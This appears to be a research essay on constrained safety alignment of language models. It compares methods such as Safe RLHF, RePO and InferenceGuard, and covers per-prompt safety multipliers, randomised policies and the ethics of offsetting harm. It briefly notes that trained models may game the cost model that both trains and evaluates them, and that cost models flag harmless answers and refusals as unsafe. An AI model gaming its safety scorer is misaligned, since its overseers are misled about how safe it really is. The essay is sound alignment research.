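Best-of-N with the calibrated λ had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, λ made little difference to the Best-of-N scores. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores that separate reward and cost models gave the same methods. The paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini tends to rate overall quality instead of judging the two separately. GPT-4o-mini is therefore poorly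 suited to measuring how much a safety limit reduces helpfulness.

### When the prompts change

A single λ is right only for the mix of prompts used to calculate it. Suppose harmful requests make up 10 percent of the calibration prompts in the earlier example. The mean cost is −3.5 even at λ = 0, so the calculation returns λ = 0 and the model gives the unsafe answer to 98 percent of harmful requests. If harmful requests later make up half of all prompts, the same model has a mean cost of 2.4, which exceeds the limit.

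*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* warns about this kind of mismatch and suggests bootstrapping as a practical remedy, but does not analyse it. The designer draws many new calibration sets at random from the original one, computes λ for each, and uses a value near the top of the range.

Bootstrapping protects against an unlucky sample but does little to protect against a real change in the prompts. If 100 of 1,000 calibration prompts are harmful, nearly every redrawn set contains between 70 and 130 harmful ones. The limit in this example binds only when more than 34 percent of requests are harmful, so practically every redrawn set gives λ = 0 again.

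A separate λ(x) for each prompt would avoid the problem, since its value does not depend on how common the prompt is. In principle, the same calculation could give λ(x) for any new prompt, by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them and minimising that prompt's own bound. Huang and colleagues and LARA both average over prompts before choosing λ, so their experiments do not show how well a per-prompt λ(x) would work.

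Noise would be the main difficulty. Errors from individual prompts partly cancel in an average over 1,000 prompts, but an estimate for one prompt depends entirely on the responses to that prompt. Suppose only 2 percent of the reference model's responses to some prompt are safe. A sample of 128 responses then has a 7.5 percent chance of containing no safe response, and if every sampled response exceeds the limit, the estimate of λ(x) grows without bound. A multiplier network trained on such estimates might smooth out some of the noise, but it would also spread high penalties to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, much as multiplier networks for robots do near hazards.

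### Penalising only the unsafe responses

Peng and colleagues restore the per-response limit that Safe RLHF dropped. In their example with costs of −10 and 5, the mean rectified cost is 2.5, and only changing the second response can reduce it. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), repeats four steps.

1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
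2. The algorithm divides the batch into safe responses, with a cost of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. It trains the model on reward alone for the safe responses. For the unsafe ones it uses the reward term minus λ times the cost term, divided by 1 + λ.
4. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's mean rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum.

RePO uses one λ for all prompts, and λ never decreases. At any point in training, the weight on cost is zero for a safe response and λ for an unsafe one, so an unsafe answer to a medical question gets the same weight as an unsafe answer about weapons. Peng and colleagues point out that this λ is a growing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense, because strong duality is likely to fail under such a strict limit.

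The penalty can grow quickly. Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of about 6 on test prompts before training, so its mean rectified cost was at least that high. With Peng and colleagues' step size of 0.1, λ would rise from its starting value of 1 to its maximum of 15 within 24 updates if violations stayed at that level.

The cost term compares each response's cost with the model's expected cost on that prompt. If a typical response to a prompt has a cost of 9, an unsafe response with a cost of 3 counts as an improvement, and the cost term makes it more likely. This lets the model improve gradually on prompts where nearly all responses are unsafe. But the method applies the cost term only to unsafe responses, so safe responses to the same prompt get no extra reinforcement for being safe.

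### How much safer RePO was

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses DPO for helpfulness and safety in turn. The cost model's figures come from the test set of a standard safety dataset. GPT-4o mostly judged responses to other prompts, many of them chosen to provoke harmful answers.

| Starting model | Method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
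|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
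| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

According to the cost model, RePO produced less than half as many unsafe responses as Safe RLHF. The rates were 3.9 percent compared with 9.4 percent for Alpaca-7B, and 8.5 percent compared with 23.3 percent for Llama3.2-3B. A low mean cost did not ensure that individual responses were safe. With Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, the mean cost was almost 7 below the limit, but nearly a quarter of the responses were unsafe.

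The cost model that produced these figures also supplied the training signal, so the models may have learned to score well on it without becoming as safe as the figures suggest. GPT-4o rated far fewer responses as safe, partly because it judged responses to more dangerous prompts, but RePO also scored well ahead on both models in its ratings.

The comparisons between RePO and Safe RLHF don't fully isolate the effect of the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues argue that they do because it is the main difference between the algorithms. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, which was trained separately with its own settings. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high. RePO's mean cost was also 5.5 lower on Llama3.2-3B, and a lower mean alone makes unsafe responses rarer. On Alpaca-7B the means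 differ by only 1.35, so the lower mean probably explains less of the gap in unsafe responses.

The best evidence comes from training runs in the paper's appendix. Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF and with RePO on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the model's mean cost started above, near or below the limit, with five random seeds for each. By the end, the model trained with Safe RLHF still gave unsafe responses to about a third of each batch of 128 prompts, while the one trained with RePO gave only a few. These counts cover training prompts and come from the same cost model, but the difference appeared in repeated runs from the same starting point.

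A stricter limit cannot raise the best possible reward, so RePO's higher reward must have another explanation. Safe RLHF had not reached its own optimum, where mean cost would rise to the limit if that earned more reward. In the Llama3.2-3B run, Peng and colleagues kept λ at 1 or above, so Safe RLHF continued to penalise cost after the mean had fallen below the limit. It probably lost some helpfulness by making safe responses even safer, which RePO does not reward.

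### The case for limiting only the average

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) defend a limit on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on every response would require a constraint on the worst case, which leads to "brittle" optimisation of the largest violation. They also object that the Lagrangian approach requires a separately tuned multiplier for each prompt, which they call "tedious".

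RePO avoids the worst-case problem by minimising the mean rectified cost, which is zero exactly when the largest violation is zero but does not depend on a single extreme response. The two models trained with RePO showed no sign of the predicted brittleness, but RePO did not fully enforce the limit, since 4 to 9 percent of responses remained unsafe. The objection about tuning does not apply to RePO, which has one λ, or to Safe RLHF, which needs only one because it limits the average. It would apply to a designer who set λ(x) by hand, but dual ascent or the calculation from sampled responses can set it automatically.

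Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. If J_r is the mean reward and J_c the mean cost, they maximise

J_r − λ max(0, J_c − d).

The penalty applies only while the mean cost is above the limit. Pandit and colleagues state that if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, λ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the mean cost within ε of the limit. This constant is too small by a factor of two, because rewards can range from −R_max to R_max and a model could gain up to 2R_max by exceeding the limit. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, a guarantee requires λ to be at least 200, not 100. In practice, they use a moderate λ without calculating it from R_max.

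Rectifying the mean does not prevent safety compensation, because very safe responses can still keep the mean below the limit. The new cost model helps by scoring every response between 0 and 1, so a very safe response cannot receive a large negative score that offsets unsafe ones. If the mean score is at most 0.05, no more than 10 percent of responses can score 0.5 or higher, but all of those could be answers to one kind of prompt.

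Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is a stronger argument for caution about limits on each response. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. When two responses are both safe, the ranking still pushes up the cost of the less safe one, sometimes above zero. They also found that the cost model reacts to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, one response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs scored it 0.05.

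When the cost model wrongly flags a harmless answer, a limit on the average lets the language model use some of its allowance on that answer and make up for it elsewhere, while a limit on each response forces it to avoid the answer. Stricter limits therefore require a more accurate cost model. A smaller cost model that Peng and colleagues trained on the same kind of data agreed with the safety labels 86 percent of the time.

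Human evaluators preferred the new method's responses in about 60 percent of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so this figure does not measure the effect of the penalty alone.

### High confidence in an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A limit on the mean cost may appear to hold on the training prompts by chance. Their method sets some prompts aside, trains the model under a slightly stricter limit, and then tests it on the prompts it set aside. The model passes if

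mean cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m ≤ limit,

where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the required confidence (about 1.65 for 95 percent). If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can go back to an earlier model.

The test helps prevent a model from passing on too little data. Under a limit of 0, a model with a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 fails with 1,000 test prompts, where the left side is 0.02, but passes with 2,000, where it is −0.13. However, the test does not detect safety compensation. If half of a model's responses have a cost of 10 and the other half have a cost of −11, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10.5, so the model also passes with 2,000 prompts even though half of its responses are unsafe.

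The method could not simply switch to per-prompt limits, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone. Its cost estimates can therefore all be too high by some amount on one prompt and too low on another without making any ranking worse. These errors may partly cancel in an average, but they would make a per-prompt limit strict for some prompts and lax for others. Huang and colleagues' limit avoids this problem because it compares the trained model with a reference model, so anything added to all the costs for one prompt cancels. A per-prompt version would also avoid the problem, but it would only require the model to improve on each prompt, and an improved model can still be unsafe.

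### A safety budget for each response

A system can also enforce a limit on each response while the model is writing it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting Sauté RL to language models. Its method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and tracks how much of a safety budget remains as the response grows. Every response starts with the same budget, so any unused budget from one prompt does not carry over to another.

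At each stage, InferenceGuard samples several short continuations. A small network takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input, and predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how much reward it will receive. The search heavily penalizes any continuation predicted to exceed the budget, keeps the best of the others and repeats. If it finds no safe continuation, it blocks the tokens that failed at each position so the next attempts differ. When the cost model can score unfinished text directly, a simpler version uses those scores instead.

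With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.0 percent of responses from Alpaca-7B within the budget, and 100 percent of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one if exceeding it carries an infinite penalty and some policy can avoid that penalty. The failures on Alpaca-7B are consistent with this theorem because the actual search considers a limited number of continuations and relies on imperfect predictions, so it does not always find the optimal policy.

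Ji and colleagues also tested versions of other search methods that subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Some had reasonable mean costs, but all exceeded the budget on some prompts and were too cautious when a response was already safe. Both problems follow from the formula for π_λ, because a fixed weight on ordinary cost leaves unsafe responses some probability and still favours lower costs among responses well within the limit. Best-of-N and beam search (which extends several partial responses at once) were the closest competitors to InferenceGuard when given a budget instead of a multiplier.

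For text, a simple fallback could in principle close the remaining gap. All the randomness comes from the language model, so the system can check a finished response before anyone sees it and send a standard refusal instead if the cost is too high. The refusal must also pass the cost model, and it might not. In another of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal described the request as "dangerous and unethical".

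### A multiplier for each pair of responses

Safe RLHF, LARA and RePO all use one number for every prompt. Constrained Preference Optimization, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, comes closer to a varying multiplier, although its constraints concern people's preferences and not safety. DPO can end up with a model that still prefers the response people rejected, if the reference model preferred it strongly enough. One version of the new method therefore gives each training pair its own constraint:

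ln π(preferred) − ln π(rejected) ≥ m,

where m is a required margin. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and its effect on training has a simple formula. If D is the reference model's value of the left side and Δr is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the correction to the left side is a smoothed version of

max(0, m − D − Δr/β).

The correction is close to zero for pairs that would satisfy the constraint anyway and large for difficult ones, as complementary slackness requires. With m = 1 and Δr = 0, it is 0 if the reference model already favours the preferred response by 5, and 6 if it favours the rejected response by 5. Yang and colleagues set Δr to zero to avoid needing a reward model. This is cautious for preference data, because the preferred response should have the higher reward and a positive Δr would make the correction smaller.

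They report benchmark results for a softer version, which replaces the constraints with one penalty of fixed strength but still adjusts the margin for each pair. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 32.6 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational ability, compared with 28.9 percent for DPO. The difference was smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where it won 25.2 percent to DPO's 24.6 percent.

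The same formula can express a limit on harm if we treat the refusal as the preferred response. In the earlier example of a harmful request, keeping the expected cost at zero means giving the unsafe answer at most a third of the time, a margin of m = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The reference model gives both responses equal probability, so D = 0, and the refusal's reward is 4 lower than the unsafe answer's, so Δr = −4. The correction is therefore 4.69, which equals λ(x) times the difference in cost, 0.31 × 15, apart from rounding.

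Setting Δr to zero is no longer cautious here, because the safe response has the lower reward. The correction would be only 0.69, and the model would still give the unsafe answer 96 percent of the time. A version for safety would therefore need a reward model to estimate how much helpfulness is lost with each refusal.

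## If the weights vary with context, do the values vary too?

With a limit of 1.5 on every prompt, the model in the running example gives harm a weight of 0 when it responds to A, 1.5 for B and 4 for C. If the costs all measure the same kind of harm, these different weights look inconsistent. On one reading, the agent's values are the same throughout, and λ(x) is only the rate at which reward would rise if the limit on that prompt were loosened. On the other, the agent cares more about harm in some contexts than in others.

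### Price or value

If the multiplier is read as a price, the values are in the reward, the cost function and the limit, which stay fixed. The multiplier varies because it also depends on the options in each context. A family with the same budget for every holiday would give up a lot for an extra hundred euros on an expensive trip and nothing on a cheap one, but it does not value money differently on the two trips. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) similarly separates the reward for the agent's mission from the constraint for the norm it must respect.

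The two readings lead to different predictions when the reward changes. Suppose a full answer to B becomes worth 8 instead of 6. An agent that valued harm in B at a fixed rate of 1.5 would now always answer, because 8 − 1.5 × 4 is positive. The constrained agent still answers 37.5 percent of the time, because the limit is the same, and λ(B) rises to 2. The price reading therefore holds for any agent that keeps solving the constrained problem. But if a designer freezes the multipliers and keeps training with r − λ(x)c as the reward, the multipliers become fixed values.

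The value reading correctly describes the trades the model makes. At the margin, the model gives up 4 units of reward to avoid a unit of harm in C, 1.5 in B and none in A. Suppose it could also give a safer answer to A, with reward 9.99 and cost 0. Under the per-prompt limit, it would still choose the original answer, with reward 10 and cost 1, because harm below the limit carries no penalty. It would choose the safer answer under the global limit and use the saved cost to answer B more often.

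Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, raise the same objection to chance constraints in engineering. Suppose one design meets each safety requirement with exactly the required probability, and another always meets them all but costs a penny more. The chance-constrained method picks the cheaper design, and the engineer may never notice the alternative. Bordley and Pollock point out that a court could hold the company liable for an injury that the extra penny would have prevented.

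Weights can vary with context and still be coherent. As shown earlier, no single λ reproduces the per-prompt solution, but r − λ(x)c still gives each response one score in each context, and a utility function may count the same harm differently in different contexts. The more serious problem for coherence is that the constrained agent sometimes strictly prefers to randomise, even under a global limit.

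### Preferring a coin toss to both of its outcomes

Consider the model's options for prompt C under the per-prompt limit.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer half the time | 6 | 1.5 | best |
| always refuse | 0 | 0 | second |
| always answer | 12 | 3 | forbidden |

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each outcome a number and values a gamble at the average of those numbers. The average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them, so no utility function can make such an agent strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. A weight can at most make the agent indifferent, as λ(C) = 4 does.

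A constant weight does not avoid the problem. Under the global limit, λ is 1.5 for every prompt, but the agent again strictly prefers a mixture. Never answering B gives a mean reward of 7.33, answering it one time in eight gives 7.58, and always answering it is forbidden.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles fit some expected utility exactly when they satisfy four conditions. The constrained agent satisfies two of them, because it can compare any two gambles and its preferences do not run in a circle. It violates the other two, continuity and independence, so no expected utility fits its preferences.

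- **Independence.** If an agent prefers one option to another, it must still prefer it when a coin toss may replace either one with the same third option. For prompt C, the agent prefers refusing to answering. Now let a coin toss replace either choice with a refusal. The first gamble is a certain refusal and the second is answering half the time, and the agent prefers the second.
- **Continuity.** If an agent ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. For prompt C, the best option is answering half the time and the worst is always answering. Any gamble that gives the worst option some probability has an expected cost above 1.5, so the agent ranks it below refusing. With no such probability, the gamble is better than refusing. No gamble in between is equally good.

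Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach the same conclusion about constrained Markov decision processes. Their two printed examples cannot describe the same environment, because a certain outcome must meet the limit in one and break it in the other, but Prompt C confirms the conclusion anyway.

Breaking independence means that the model can follow the optimal policy only by carrying out a plan it would reject if it reconsidered. Suppose the model tosses its coin for a request of type C and the coin lands on "answer". Answering now has a certain cost of 3, which the limit would forbid if the model applied it again at that moment. The model would then have to keep tossing until the coin landed on "refuse".

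Randomising is also hard to justify to users. If two people sent the same request, one could get an answer and the other a refusal purely because of a coin toss. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives this as a reason to care about policies that do not randomise, since a coin toss raises questions of accountability that recording the random seed does not settle. The randomising is at least limited, because with n constraints there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. In the running example, the optimal policy randomises for one prompt under the single global limit and for two of the three prompts under the per-prompt limits.

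### When it pays not to know

Free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off, because it can ignore the information, but it can make a constrained agent worse off. Suppose half of all requests are of type A and half of type C, and the model cannot tell them apart. It then faces a single context, in which a full answer has an expected reward of 11 and an expected cost of 2. If the expected cost is limited to 1.5, the model can answer 75 percent of the time, for a mean reward of 8.25.

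If the model now has a classifier that tells A from C perfectly, there are two contexts, each with a limit of 1.5. The model always answers A and answers C half the time, and its mean reward falls to 8. Under a global limit, the same classifier would raise the mean reward to 9, because the model could answer C two-thirds of the time.

*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, the 1974 paper behind what decision analysts call Blau's dilemma, gave an example of this effect in which perfect information has negative value under a chance constraint. The effect matters for per-prompt limits because somebody has to decide what counts as one context. A developer who is rewarded for helpfulness has a reason to leave harmful and harmless requests grouped as one context. Separating them lowers the reward by protecting people whom the coarser limit left exposed, which is partly a point in favour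 of the per-prompt limit. But that protection is limited by the model's ability, or its developer's willingness, to tell requests apart.

### Can a reward express a limit?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Limits on expected cost are one of the main challenges to it.

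*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the reward hypothesis through a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob. The paper suggests treating reward as Alice's means of conveying the task and not as the task itself, which fits the price reading of λ(x). It then proves that some tasks cannot be conveyed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. In one example, two states have the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state.

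A global limit can create the same kind of task. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a full answer with reward 12 and cost 3. The limit on mean cost is 1.5, and the model may not randomise. Its best policy is to answer either prompt and refuse the other. Let a and b be how much more some substitute reward gives for answering the first and second prompts, respectively, than for refusing them.

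- For answering only the first to be at least as good as answering both, b must be zero or negative.
- For answering only the second to be at least as good as answering both, a must be zero or negative.
- Refusing both is then at least as good as answering either one.

Whether the model should answer one prompt depends on what it does with the other. A sum of separate rewards cannot represent that dependence, so no reward can rank the two acceptable policies above the other two.

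Bowling and colleagues show that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express a goal exactly when the goal meets five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth, which Bowling and colleagues add, requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the step. The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals but generally false of a limit on expected cost.

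Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum with fixed weights. Maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another is not equivalent to such a sum, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the threshold.

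How much this matters depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank every policy correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the best policy. If a designer only needs the right policy to rank first, a reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, because the designer can reward the action that the policy takes. As in the monitoring problem, a policy that has to randomise can be among the best under some reward, but never the only best one.

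*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the right λ reduces the problem to ordinary reward maximisation. It gives rock-paper-scissors as an analogy. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average, but an opponent who can adapt could exploit any strategy except playing each move a third of the time. Here the multiplier plays the opponent's role. At λ(C) = 4 every answer rate gets the same score, but dual ascent keeps the multiplier at 4 only if the model answers half the time.

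The post concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints. Reward-based methods can still help with these problems, since an algorithm can keep adjusting the weights while an ordinary learning method improves the policy.

### What it takes to avoid the coin toss

An almost-sure limit removes the preference for randomising. It forbids answering C half the time as well as always answering it, so no mixture is better than both of its parts.

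In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an agent for which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. These preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory but satisfy the others, including independence. The agent's utility has two parts in lexicographic order, so it first compares the probability of the unsafe outcome and uses reward only to break ties. In a finite environment with discounting, one deterministic policy is optimal for this agent from every starting state. Under a limit on expected cost, the optimal policy may need to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

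The drawback is that ties rarely occur. If answering A had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the unsafe outcome and refusing had none, the agent would refuse A however useful the answer was. Almost every action carries some tiny risk, so reward would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

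A designer can instead use a large finite penalty, which satisfies all four conditions. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study systems without randomness that must never enter a set of failure states. They prove that some finite penalty always makes the best policy both safe and optimal for the original task, and that any larger penalty works too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step, and it takes only safe actions if

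C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and H is the number of steps within which an agent that can no longer avoid harm must reach it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 when H is 10 and 1.73 when H is 100.

When outcomes are random, a finite penalty determines how much risk the agent will accept for a given gain. In the earlier example, answering both requests gained 10 units of reward and broke the budget one time in a hundred, so the penalty had to exceed 1,000 to deter the agent. A penalty of 10,000 would also deter it, but the agent would still take any risk below one in a thousand for the same gain. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty that leads the agent to learn behaviour that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and estimates this penalty during training.

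Because the formula depends on H, a penalty that is large enough in one environment may be too small in another. Like λ(x), the penalty is whatever number keeps the agent within the limit in the circumstances, so it isn't a fixed measure of how bad the harm is.

### Which harms can be averaged?

Whether the weights *should* vary depends on the kind of harm. For some harms, only the total matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a cut in one place makes up for an equal emission in another. For harms like this, it is wasteful to set different prices for the same amount of harm.

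In the running example, the per-prompt policy has a mean cost of 1.33 and a mean reward of 6.08. A model that always answers A and C but never B has the same mean cost and a mean reward of 7.33. If that model instead answered C only about 69 percent of the time, its mean reward would be 6.08 and its mean cost would fall to 1.02. So if the harms can be pooled, the per-prompt policy causes about 30 percent more harm than necessary for the help it gives.

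The case against pooling is that the extra reward comes from answering C every time, which doubles C's expected harm from 1.5 to 3. If that harm falls on the people who send C, refusing B does not help them. The designer has to choose between a single weight, which counts every unit of harm equally but lets some people bear much more of it than others, and equal limits, which cap the harm to each person but require the weights to differ.

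Philosophers have debated a closely related question, whether a person may impose a risk and make up for it by reducing risk elsewhere. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, think it is only sometimes permissible to pair an action that imposes an excessive risk with one that reduces risk by the same amount. Byrne, in *Increasing the risk that someone will die without increasing the risk*, defends such offsetting, including for carbon emissions.

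Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, reports Barry and Cullity's view that offsetting by "sequestering", such as taking carbon back out of the air, often makes the original action permissible, while "forestalling", such as preventing someone else's emissions, typically does not. Berkey doubts that the distinction can justify this difference in permissibility. A model's refusals fit neither description well, because refusing B does not undo any harm, and the harm it prevents is harm the model itself would have caused. Counting the refusal as a credit assumes that the model was entitled to cause that harm.

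In a later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, Barry and Cullity draw a more useful distinction between actions that may change who gets harmed and actions that make some person's prospects worse. For the three prompts, the answer then depends on who sends them. If everyone sends A, B and C equally often, switching from the per-prompt policy to the one that never answers B leaves each person's average cost at 1.33 and raises their average reward from 6.08 to 7.33. Nobody's prospects get worse, so there is little to object to. But if some people send only C, the switch doubles their expected cost, and the benefit to people who send other prompts doesn't answer their complaint.

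This also means that a per-prompt limit can fail to protect individual people. For example, users could send a thousand different prompts asking for help harassing the same person, and each could stay within the limit. When the harm falls on third parties, the limit would have to apply to the total harm to each victim, which is much harder to measure than the harm from a single response.

Many systems cause both kinds of harm, and a designer can then use both kinds of limit. Suppose the mean cost must not exceed 1.5 and no single prompt may have an expected cost above 2. The best policy always answers A, answers C two times in three and answers B 37.5 percent of the time, for a mean reward of 6.75. The weight on cost is 1.5 for A and B and 4 for C. Of C's weight, 1.5 comes from the limit on the mean, which applies the same weight to every prompt, and the other 2.5 comes from the per-prompt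 limit. Because A's weight is now positive too, the model would choose the safer answer to A that it rejected under the per-prompt limit alone.
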